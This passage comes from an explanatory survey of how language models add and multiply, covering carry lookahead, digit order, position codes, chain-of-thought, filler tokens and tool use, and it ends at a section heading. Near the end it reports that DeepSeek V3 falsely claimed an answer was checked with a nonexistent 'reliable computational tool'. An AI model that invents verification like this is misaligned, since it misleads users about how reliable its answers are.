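| tens total nine, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

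The models had trouble with the sums that the rule predicts would be hard, but they did better on them than the rule allows. A model that used only the tens column could not tell the last two kinds of sum apart. Any tendency to add a carry would raise its score on one kind and lower its score on the other by the same amount, so the two scores should add up to about 100 per cent. They add up to 148 per cent for Mistral, 143 for Gemma 2 2B and 174 for Gemma 2 9B, so all three models must get some information from the units column.

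The continuous carry signal that Wen and colleagues described in Qwen3-4B would explain this. For 246 + 155, the signal into the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, just enough for a carry. For 256 + 142, it is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, just too little. With a little noise, a model would often confuse the two but still do better than chance. Wen and colleagues found that errors were most common where the signal was close to a whole number. In the longer chains above, the signals for the leading digit are 1.0000 for 4,999 + 5,001 and 0.9999 for 4,999 + 5,000, which are much harder to tell apart. "One digit ahead" is therefore a fair description of the range over which the models have clear carry information, though they have some weaker information from digits beyond it.

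Adding more numbers makes the problem worse, because the carries get larger. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as high as 3, so the carry out of it is uncertain when its digits total 7 to 9, 17 to 19 or 27 to 29. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits total 28, which suggests a carry of 2, but the 2 carried from the units column raises the total to 30 and the carry to 3. Baeumel and colleagues calculated how often a model should get the first digit right if it looked one column ahead and chose at random when the carry was uncertain.

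| Numbers added | Uncertain totals | Predicted accuracy on the first digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 19 | 97.4% |
| 4 | 9 of 37 | 87.8% |
| 8 | 49 of 73 | 66.4% |
| 11 | 90 of 100 | 55.0% |

The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma followed this decline closely, then fell below it with about eight or more numbers. Baeumel and colleagues call the prediction an upper bound, but Gemma 2 9B exceeded it with two numbers, getting 98.8 per cent of first digits right. The prediction also treats all column totals as equally likely. Nine is the most common total for two random digits, and accounting for how often each total occurs lowers the prediction for two numbers to 95 per cent. This makes Gemma's result stronger evidence that it uses more than one digit of lookahead.

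The neurons that serve the tens digit also supply the estimated carry into the hundreds digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), by the same group, had identified neurons that serve particular digit positions. Baeumel and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the tens-digit neurons with their activity on 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. Over 200 such swaps, the probability of the original first digit (here 5) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher (here 6) rose by 48.8.

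Larger tokens don't remove the limit, because carries also cross from one token to the next. Llama 3 70B wrote the answers to six-digit sums in two tokens, so the thousands digit came at the end of the first token. It got that digit right in 79 per cent of sums without carries, 67 per cent of those where the hundreds column produced a carry, and 48 per cent of those where a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds. But the model also made many mistakes in sums without any carries, so limited lookahead doesn't explain all its errors.

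### Writing the lowest digit first

A model that writes the ones digit first doesn't have to look ahead. For each digit, it needs only the two digits in that column and a carry of 0 or 1. It can work out the carry from the digit it has just written, as the 57-parameter *MicroAdder* does. If the two digits in the previous column add up to nine, a written 0 means there is a carry and a 9 means there isn't. The model writes the answer to 4,999 + 5,001 as 00001, which has to be reversed to give 10,000.

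*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) was an early test of writing answers in reverse, with the last digit first. It trained a transformer of 10.6 million parameters from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits, with one token per character. With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off just above 85 per cent, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, the model went from failing to almost perfect as the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 4,000. It still got at least 99.9 per cent right when half of all three-digit numbers were missing from its training sums, so it had not simply memorised those sums.

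The comparison is slightly biased towards the reversed format because only the reversed examples had a dollar sign at each end, and such markers had helped in both formats. Reversal makes addition easier to learn from few examples, but a model can learn to add short numbers without it. In the later experiment by Baeumel and colleagues on tokens in questions and answers, the best small models that wrote answers one digit at a time got every three-digit sum right with the highest digit first.

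Reversing the digits doesn't always help. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of the same size on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000. The model trained on ordinary answers learned faster than the one trained on reversed answers. Both learned the highest digit first and the ones digit last, even though the reversed model had to write the ones digit first. The order of learning was the same in models of up to 100 million parameters, in a pretrained model with a billion, and with other ways of encoding positions.

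Zhao and colleagues explain this by the simple correlations a network can learn. A large hundreds digit in the question makes a large total more likely, so the model quickly learns to approximate the leading digit. No single digit in the question gives information about the answer's ones digit, because the other three numbers make all ten outcomes equally likely. This changes once the model can compute the carry from the ones column. If there was no carry, for example, the column totalled less than ten, so a large digit in the question means a large digit in the answer.

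To test this, they replaced the thousands digit of the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model then failed to learn any of the lower digits, although the ones digit depends on only four digits of the question. The same happened when they left the answers correct but excluded the thousands digit from the training penalty, so the random labels were not the cause.

The two sets of experiments don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in the number of addends and the amount of data. Reversing the digits gives the model a simpler rule to follow, but a model trained by gradient descent first learns whatever reduces its errors soonest, which here was the approximate size of the answer.

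### Labels for place value

A model that writes the lowest digit first must still find the right two digits in the question. If it learns that they are always, say, four and eight tokens back, it will fail when the numbers get longer. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) reports that standard transformers struggled with long addition even with the lowest digit first and several million training examples. It also reports that earlier models had to train on numbers of up to 40 digits to add 100-digit numbers, and that success depended on chance, since a model was nearly perfect at 100 digits with one random start and got nothing right at 90 with another.

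A better position code can match digits by place value for the model. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives the same label to all digits with the same place value. In 36 + 59 = 95, the ones digits (6, 9 and 5) might all have label 12, and the tens digits (3, 5 and 9) label 13. The starting label is random for each example, so the model also trains on high labels that only very long numbers would otherwise use. A similar code, Abacus embeddings, let the transformers in the 2024 embeddings paper add numbers with 100 or more digits.

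These codes give the model information that it would otherwise have to learn. To assign the labels, a program has to find the numbers in the text, which is easy when every example is a sum in a fixed format but much harder in ordinary prose. The codes also suit addition better than multiplication. One label can connect the three digits that share a place in a sum, but each digit of a product depends on several pairs of digits from different places, so no single label can match them all. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) reports that position coupling extends to longer products when one factor has two digits.

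### Multiplying by columns

The school method for 4,738 × 6,251 writes out four rows and adds them. The same sixteen products of single digits can instead be sorted by place. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. The product of aᵢ and bⱼ belongs in column i + j, so column k has the total

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

As in addition, each column's total includes any carry from the previous column. The last digit of that total goes into the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column.

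| Place | Products | Total | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8×1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 3×1 + 8×5 | 43 | 43 | 3 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 7×1 + 3×5 + 8×2 | 38 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Thousands | 4×1 + 7×5 + 3×2 + 8×6 | 93 | 97 | 7 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 4×5 + 7×2 + 3×6 | 52 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×2 + 7×6 | 50 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Millions | 4×6 | 24 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
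| Ten millions | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The digits written, from the bottom row up, are 29,617,238.

The middle columns contain the most products. The thousands column has four, and the ones and millions columns have one each. The carries are also much larger than in a sum of two numbers, where they never exceed 1.

A rough estimate of the product is usually enough to determine its leading digit, although strictly that digit depends on all sixteen products, because carries can come from any column. In this example, any carry from 0 to 5 into the millions column leaves the first digit at 2. But a middle digit changes if the carry is off by even one. If the carry into the ten thousands column were 8 instead of 9, the total would be 60 instead of 61, and the digit would be 0 instead of 1. The middle digits therefore need many products and an exact total, which explains why they are the last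 digits that so many models get right.

### Stuck on the middle digits

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied how training fails on these digits. They trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. Every digit was a separate token, and both factors and the answer were written with the lowest digit first, so neither the grouping of digits into tokens nor their order hindered training.

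With ordinary training on questions and answers, this two-layer model got less than 1 per cent of the products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer model quickly learned the ones, tens and ten-millions digits, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits from the thousands to the millions. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right. When Bai and colleagues trained it for 60 passes through the data instead of 13, its accuracy on whole products and on individual digits stayed the same.

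Yet the two-layer design is large enough for the task. Bai and colleagues trained it on the same products with a different method, and it got 100 per cent right.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) had developed that method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. It gradually removes the written steps from the training examples. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408, all with their digits reversed. The partial products take six tokens, 84+063. In the next stage, the researchers delete the first of these tokens and continue training, so the model has to manage without it. After six deletions, the model writes only the answer. For longer products, the researchers remove several tokens at a time.

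Deng and colleagues got worse results when they removed tokens twice as fast, or when they removed them from the end of the steps instead of the beginning. The table shows their results for GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million parameters, after training on 808,000 multiplication problems of each size.

| Digits in each factor | Trained on answers only | Trained to write the steps | Steps gradually removed |
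|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

With nine-digit factors, the model that wrote no steps was also 11 times faster than the one that wrote them. The same model still had to write some of the steps for 11-digit factors.

### How the successful model multiplies

Bai and colleagues then compared the two-layer model that had learned to multiply with the one that had not. They changed one digit in the question at a time and measured how much the logits for each answer digit moved. In the successful model, the logits for the middle answer digits moved when any digit they depend on was changed, but in the other model, changing some of the lower digits hardly moved them.

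The successful model splits the work between its layers. In the first layer, each attention head attends to only one digit from each factor, and different heads and positions handle different pairs. The information about each pair stays at the position where the head collected it. To produce each answer digit, the heads in the second layer attend back to the positions that hold the pairs used to compute it.

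In 4,738 × 6,251, the hundreds digit depends on 7×1, 3×5 and 8×2, plus a carry from the columns to the right. The model receives the factors with their digits reversed, as 8374 and 1526. In the average attention patterns that Bai and colleagues found, the model collects the pair 7 and 1 at the position of the 1. At the position of the 2, one head collects 3 and 5, and another collects 8 and 2. At the first answer digit, the heads collect the two pairs from the tens column, which are 3 and 1, and 8 and 5. The second layer fetches all these pairs to produce the hundreds digit. Bai and colleagues were less sure where the model gets 8×1, which has little effect on the hundreds digit.

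Storing the pairs first saves a lot of work, because two layers are enough to combine products from across the question. Each first-layer head produces a weighted sum of its codes for the two digits, which identifies the pair but isn't yet their product. The codes are again Fourier features. In the last layer, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another parallel to it, so parity and the remainder after division by five together determine the digit. Bai and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the model that failed.

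They also used probes to look for the running total in each column, including the carry it receives. In the example, these totals are 8, 43, 42, 97, 61, 56, 29 and 2. The last digit of each total goes into the answer and the rest is carried to the next column, so the model needs nothing else from the columns below. The probes read these totals much more accurately from the successful model.

For stronger evidence than probes can give, Bai and colleagues went back to training without written steps and added a second penalty:

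total penalty = penalty for wrong answer tokens + λ × average squared error of the running totals

Here λ sets the weight of the new part. A linear readout from two second-layer heads had to predict the running total at each answer position. With this change, the two-layer model got 99 per cent of the products right. It learned the digits at both ends first, then worked inwards, and its attention formed a similar pattern of stored pairs. The missing running totals were therefore a large part of why ordinary training failed. But someone who already knows how to multiply must supply the totals, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix suits only this task.

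### How general the failure is

Models trained in the ordinary way can score well above 1 per cent. In Deng and colleagues' table, GPT-2 Small reaches 29 per cent on the same kind of product, with ten times as many examples and earlier training on text. The table also lists MathGLM, which wrote answers directly, at 80 per cent with 100 million parameters and 95 per cent with two billion. Adding only layers didn't help Bai and colleagues' model, but larger models with more data can learn most four-digit products. By 2026, the best commercial models got even nine-digit products right in an informal test.

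The input format can matter just as much. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* describes a six-layer transformer trained on a million four-digit products, with the highest digit first and no written steps. The training data included extra examples with many carries. With spaces between all the digits, three runs reached 89, 80 and 78 per cent. Without spaces, the only run reached 1 per cent and never learned the middle digits.

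The digits were separate tokens in both versions, so the spaces did not change how the digits were grouped. The researchers suggest that a space gives the model a free position where it can prepare the next digit. At a digit's own position, the same vector has to represent that digit and predict the next one. The researchers didn't test whether the effect came from this extra computation or from a clearer layout of the columns.

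In the model with spaces, the vector just before an answer digit stored the carry as a position on a ring. For the thousands digit, the researchers took pairs of problems with the same column total but carries of 5 and 10, and copied this vector from one problem to the other. When they copied it after the fifth of six layers, the answer changed to match the copied carry in 84 per cent of cases. Because the column totals were equal, the vector may have held the total plus the carry, much like the running totals in Bai and colleagues' model.

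The remaining errors were mostly in the thousands and ten-thousands digits, and the wrong digit was nearly always off by one. Either a carry that is off by one or a small error in the circular code for the digit would produce these errors.

### Multiplication on a grid

Bai and colleagues blame the failure on long-range dependencies, in which a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that multiplication doesn't have to involve them. A pupil who multiplies on paper works with a few neighbouring digits at a time. The long distances appear when someone writes both numbers in one line and has a network produce the answer in a fixed number of steps.

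Wei writes two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its row's digit and its column's digit. At every step, the values move diagonally towards one edge, where those with the same place value are added together. Each cell along that edge keeps the remainder after division by two and passes the carry to its neighbour. No cell uses information from beyond the cells next to it.

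A small network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six binary digits. The same network updates every cell, with rounding to whole numbers after each step, until the grid stops changing. It got every tested product right for factors of up to 4,096 binary digits (about 1,233 decimal digits), which is 683 times the longest training length. However, the tests at the greater lengths used only 50 pairs each.

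The result supports Wei's main point, that the same product can be hard or easy to learn depending on its layout and the steps allowed. It is weaker as an answer to Bai and colleagues, because each cell of the grid already contains the product of the right two digits, and the cell's position determines which column that product belongs to. Wei's network only has to add up these products. It doesn't have to find and combine the right pairs of digits, which is what the ordinary transformer failed to learn.

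The training also provided every intermediate step. Each example showed a grid partway through a calculation and the correct grid one step later, which helps far more than a question and its answer. In this respect the method resembles the running totals and the gradually removed steps. Binary digits also make the task easier, because the product of two binary digits is always 0 or 1, while the product of two decimal digits can be as high as 81.

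The grid wasn't enough on its own. Wei trained several other networks on it in the same way, including transformers with about 6,600 parameters, and they all learned to predict a single step perfectly. But their errors built up when they repeated the step, and they got nothing right on numbers longer than those in training.

A distant digit can also affect the answer on the grid, but its influence travels one cell at a time, and Wei doesn't count this as a long-range dependency. So the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, from 18 steps for 16 binary digits to 4,106 steps for 4,096 digits. A language model could take that many steps only by writing more tokens.

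## What written working changes

Writing out intermediate steps can let a language model calculate a long product that it would otherwise guess, because the model can do more computation than one forward pass allows. Each token it writes adds another run through all the layers. The token stays in the text, so later runs can use attention to read the result instead of computing it again. Each step can also be small enough for the model to get it right almost every time.

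To multiply 4,738 by 6,251, the model can split 6,251 into 6,000, 200, 50 and 1, multiply 4,738 by each part, and add the results one at a time.

| The model writes | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| 4,738 × 1 = 4,738 | copy the number |
| 4,738 × 50 = 236,900 | multiply four digits by 5 with carries, append one zero |
| 4,738 × 200 = 947,600 | multiply four digits by 2 with carries, append two zeros |
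| 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000 | multiply four digits by 6 with carries, append three zeros |
| 4,738 + 236,900 = 241,638 | find the digits with the same place value, add them with carries |
| 241,638 + 947,600 = 1,189,238 | the same |
| 1,189,238 + 28,428,000 = 29,617,238 | the same |

The results in these lines have 45 digits, compared with eight in the bare answer, so a model with one token per digit gets at least 45 forward passes instead of eight. Each digit also takes less work. To write the 7 in 29,617,238 directly, the model has to add four products and a carry, for a column total of 97. With written working, no column total exceeds 48 in the multiplications or 17 in the additions.

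Some digits are still harder than others, because the model writes each line from the highest digit down. In 4,738 × 6 = 28,428, the hundreds digit comes from 6 × 7 = 42 plus the carry from the tens. That carry is 2, because the tens column gives 6 × 3 = 18, and the 4 carried from 6 × 8 = 48 in the ones column raises it to 22. A model that calculates each carry from the next column alone would carry 1 from the 18 and write 28,328.

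Splitting by place value also seems to suit models. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the probability that two Qwen models assigned to the opening words of three methods: column multiplication, splitting by place value, and rounding followed by a correction. On average, both models favoured splitting by place value. Extra training on any one method lowered their accuracy.

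### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues introduced this kind of working in 2021 and called it a "scratchpad". They trained models to write out long additions column by column, including each carry, before giving the total. On sums longer than the training examples, these models did much better than models trained to answer directly.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models could write out their working without special training. When the prompt included a few worked examples, a model wrote similar steps for a new problem. Wei's group called this technique chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima and colleagues then got the same behaviour without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

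Ordinary worked examples leave out details such as where a carry goes. Also in 2022, Hattie Zhou and colleagues wrote prompts that spelled out every operation of an algorithm, and their model could then add numbers much longer than those in the examples.

Reasoning models write out their working without being asked. OpenAI released one, o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in early 2025. Training usually has the model attempt a problem many times and reinforces the attempts that end in the right answer. Models trained this way often check a step or start again. Training can also reward each correct step, and Ni cites evidence that this makes arithmetic more reliable than rewarding only the final answer does.

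### What the extra passes make possible

In one forward pass, a chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the stack of layers. Writing a token removes this limit, because the result from the top of the stack goes back in at the bottom. If a model with 32 layers writes 45 tokens, the last token can depend on a chain of 1,440 layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that written working adds little to what a transformer can solve if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

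Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result the same year for transformers with a fixed number of layers and a small fixed number of bits per internal value. Such a model can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, as long as its vectors grow with the logarithm of the question's length. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² small operations, so a number of tokens proportional to n² is enough. Feng and colleagues had shown that the same kind of model, without written tokens, must grow faster than any power of n to multiply such numbers.

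These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) explains why working also makes multiplication easier to learn. Suppose the training examples contain only products of single digits, multiplications by 10, and additions. A model that writes its working can still solve 4 × 23, because it has practised every kind of step involved:

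4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 10 = 80, 4 × 3 = 12, 80 + 12 = 92

A model that answers directly may have to learn products of one-digit and two-digit numbers as a separate task. Written working reduces the number of products to learn, and the reduction is larger for longer numbers. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, but only 81,000 ways to multiply a four-digit number by a digit from 1 to 9.

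The experiments by Deng and colleagues agree with this, since GPT-2 learned long products with written steps but not from answers alone.

### How errors multiply

The working for 4,738 × 6,251 contains 16 products of single digits and 21 digits of running totals, or nearly 40 small steps. One wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. If each step is right with probability r and errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability rⁿ. The table shows this probability for 40 steps and for 200, about the number the same method needs to multiply two nine-digit numbers.

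| Reliability of each step | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 98% |

Written working therefore helps only if the steps are very reliable. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right still gets a third of these four-digit products wrong.

Models' actual errors are at least partly independent. Bie and colleagues tested this on direct addition, using sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, where a column totals nine or ten. If a model errs independently and with the same probability on each such carry, the number of carries it gets right before its first mistake should follow a simple formula. The results for Google's Gemma 3 27B matched that formula very closely. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline carry.

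Balter and colleagues roughly estimated the number of operations in a multiplication by multiplying the total number of digits in both factors by the number of non-zero digits. For 4,738 × 6,251, this gives 8 × 8 = 64. The models' accuracy fell sharply as this estimate rose and was often close to zero above 100. Independent errors at each step would produce a decline like this, but so would steps that get harder as the numbers get longer.

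Checking can slow the decline. Suppose a model gets a step wrong with probability p, a check catches a share c of the errors and never rejects a correct result, and the model redoes any step that fails the check. The remaining error rate per step is then

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

With p = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.001. A check that catches nine errors in ten therefore raises the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and the chance of getting all 40 steps right from 67 to 96 per cent.

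The formula assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first. If a model always gets a certain carry wrong, repeating the step in the same way won't help, so a different method makes a better check. One method compares remainders after division by nine, which are easy to find by adding up a number's digits. The remainders of 4,738 and 6,251 are 4 and 5. Their product is 20, which leaves a remainder of 2, and so does the correct answer, 29,617,238. The wrong answer 29,217,238 leaves 7, so this test catches an error that an estimate of 30 million would miss. It catches any single wrong digit except a 0 in place of a 9 or the reverse.

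A model's own checks can fail too. *are llms any good at mental math* quotes a model's working for 1,234,567 × 8,901,234. The model correctly rewrote the second factor as 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then wrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 12,234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. It detected that something had gone wrong and multiplied the original numbers again without any steps. This produced a very good estimate, 10,989,343,694,778, which is 0.0016 per cent higher than the correct answer of 10,989,169,755,678.

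Even correct working doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a word problem about how many flowers each of two daughters planted. The working ends with 10 / 2 = 5, but the model then gives "Final Answer: 6".

### Eight models on nine numerical tasks

Kreitner and colleagues measured how much eight large models from 2025 depend on written working. They set 500 problems for each of nine tasks, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Three tasks required comparing numbers: finding the largest or smallest, choosing the right interval, and sorting. The others were addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, averages and standard deviations. Where a model allowed it, they ran the model once with as much reasoning as possible and once with little or none.

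The comparisons were easy for nearly all the models. On addition and subtraction, the models scored between 79 and 100 per cent on log-sMAPE, which measures closeness in digits, and most scores were nearly perfect. Without long reasoning, however, they got only 50 to 82 per cent of the answers exactly right.

Models did much worse on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations without long reasoning. No model scored above 60 per cent on log-sMAPE for any of them, and the highest score was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51 per cent on division. The table shows exact answers for the models with reasoning results.

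| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, long reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, long reasoning | Tokens per multiplication, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT OSS 120B | not tested | 89.4% | not tested | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
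| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

With little room for working, GPT-5 got 14.2 per cent of products exactly right, and each of these counts as 100 per cent on log-sMAPE. Its average log-sMAPE score of 30.9 therefore implies an average of about 19 per cent for the wrong answers, or roughly three correct leading digits out of 15. The same calculation gives three to four digits for the other models. The models mostly produced fairly good estimates of products without working, whereas GPT-5 nearly always produced the exact number with long reasoning.

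Kreitner and colleagues say models needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, but in their detailed results GPT OSS 120B got 87.2 per cent of products right with an average of 1,820 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash used over seven times as many and got only 27.8 per cent right, so more tokens don't guarantee a better result. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes fewer than 700 digits of rows and running totals. GPT-5 averaged 8,749 tokens, many times more than one clean calculation needs, and the rest presumably includes explanation, checking and fresh starts.

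Even with long reasoning, the models got most answers wrong on the hardest tasks. GPT-5 got 46.8 per cent of powers and 34.4 per cent of standard deviations exactly right, and the other models got less than 14 per cent of either.

Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out that some commercial models secretly used a calculator. The prompts forbade it, the visible reasoning looked like hand calculation, and the models often made mistakes. But the companies control their servers, so the researchers treat these models' scores as upper limits.

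### Newer models with and without working

In August 2026, Ni published a test of Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest thinking settings. The test covered 44 combinations of basic numerical task and number format, and its table lists numbers of ordinary length separately from longer ones.

| Gemini 3 setting | Ordinary lengths | Longer numbers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% | 293 |
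| high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% | 6,247 |

Thinking greatly raised accuracy on longer numbers but slightly lowered it on ordinary ones. Ni notes that extra reasoning can introduce new errors on ordinary numbers. On longer numbers, thinking helped nearly three times as much with carrying out procedures as with reading and comparing numbers. Replies in the minimal setting averaged 169 tokens, enough for some visible steps, so they don't show what the model can do with no working at all.

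In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models the same 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers, each after ten solved examples, and required immediate answers. GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0, Kimi K2.5 92.0, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7 and GPT-5.2 33.2. The best models can therefore multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly without written steps. Baherwani and colleagues say that five-digit factors are still beyond frontier models without working.

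The exact figures are less certain. Some models wrote working despite the instructions, and the researchers discarded those replies. Discarding them may have removed harder problems and raised the scores of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Scores also depend on how a model is run. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3 per cent right through an online service but 90.6 per cent on the researchers' own machines.

The perfect scores in *LLM Mental Math* come from a different kind of test, in which models could write out their working. In June 2026, three models got all 35 answers right, Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10. These tests all date from August 2026 or earlier, so current models may do better.

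### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Written working gives a model extra forward passes and a place to store results. Researchers can separate the two by adding filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't record any results.

Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but they don't allow a longer chain of steps, because they don't carry intermediate results back to the first layer. They could help with work the model can do in parallel, such as adding up several columns before handling the carries.

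Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered directly. This agrees with Singh and Strouse's finding that extra spaces didn't help GPT-3.5 add.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that some later models do benefit from extra tokens in the prompt. He generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99 and asked the models to answer immediately. One version of the prompt contained the question ten times, and another had a count from 1 to 100 after the question.

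| Model | Question once | Question ten times | Question, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Repeating the question was generally more reliable than filler, and most of the gain came from the first few copies. In a larger run, Opus 4.5 went from 46 to 55 per cent with a single repeat, reached 60 per cent with five copies, and stayed there with 40. Unlike filler, repetition lets the model read each number again after the whole question. While reading 36 in the second copy of 36 + 59, for example, it can already use the 59. Repeating a sum with commas also helped GPT-3.5, but that was because the commas regrouped the digits.

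In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 70.6 to 77.9. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did slightly worse when they counted. The type of filler also matters, in ways that are hard to predict. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy to almost zero, because the model produced very long text instead of short answers.

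It isn't clear that models always use filler for extra calculation. Opus 4.5 gained about nine percentage points when the filler came after the question and less than two when it came before, which fits the idea of extra calculation. But Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3 235B with the filler positions blocked from reading the question, and its accuracy on multiplication was 60.7 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent with normal filler and 57.3 per cent with none. In this test, the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention.

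*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides stronger evidence of calculation on another task. DeepSeek V3 solved short chains of equations, in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised its accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent. The researchers could read the intermediate values from the vectors at the filler positions. When they copied the information stored there from one problem into another, the model's answer changed in about 35 per cent of cases. Most of the new answers were wrong, but in 6.4 per cent of all cases the model gave the exact answer to the other problem.

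In the same experiment, the intermediate values with filler formed in the same order through the layers as in a direct answer, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value formed just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore appears to give the model more positions for the same single-pass computation, which helps explain why its gains are usually much smaller than those from written working.

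### Calculators and code

A model with access to a calculator or a programming language can request 4,738 × 6,251 in only a few tokens. Python handles whole numbers of any practical length exactly, but GPT-5 needed thousands of tokens for a long product and still made some mistakes. Ni recommends tools where reliability matters most, such as in medicine, where a misread decimal point in a dose can be fatal.

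Kreitner and colleagues accept that tools give correct results but call both tools and long reasoning "crutches". To use a tool, a model has to recognise that it needs a calculation, write the request correctly and wait for the reply, and each step adds delay or a chance of error. The model also can't use a number that exists only in an external program for further internal steps during a forward pass. This objection matters most for work with thousands of small calculations and is weak for a single product in which every digit counts.

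When a model has tools, most of the remaining errors come from how it uses them. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes didn't use its code tool or miscopied the result, and in *LLM Mental Math*, DeepSeek V3's output included a claim that an answer had been checked with a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist. A record of the tool calls is therefore better evidence of how a model got its answer than the explanation in its output.

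Tools aren't always exact, either. The answer key for *LLM Mental Math* originally had a wrong answer to its hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, because the answer had been calculated in JavaScript. JavaScript normally uses the same 64-bit number format as BitTokens, and near the correct product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, that format can hold only multiples of 16.

Some developers have tried to avoid a separate request. *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly* (Posch, 2026) describes chat programs that detect a sum and pass it to a calculator themselves. It also describes a project by Videla that monitored a model's internal state, identified the calculation it was doing, and inserted the correct result before the model continued. This worked to some extent but ultimately failed. Posch's claim that a language model can never calculate reliably goes too far, given GPT-5's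 results with long reasoning and the tiny trained adders with perfect test scores.

A model with a calculator still benefits from being able to estimate. If it leaves out the last digit of one number and enters 4,738 × 625, the calculator correctly returns 2,961,250. The model can catch the mistake if it expects a product of about 30 million.

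## Whether a model can tell its guesses from its calculations

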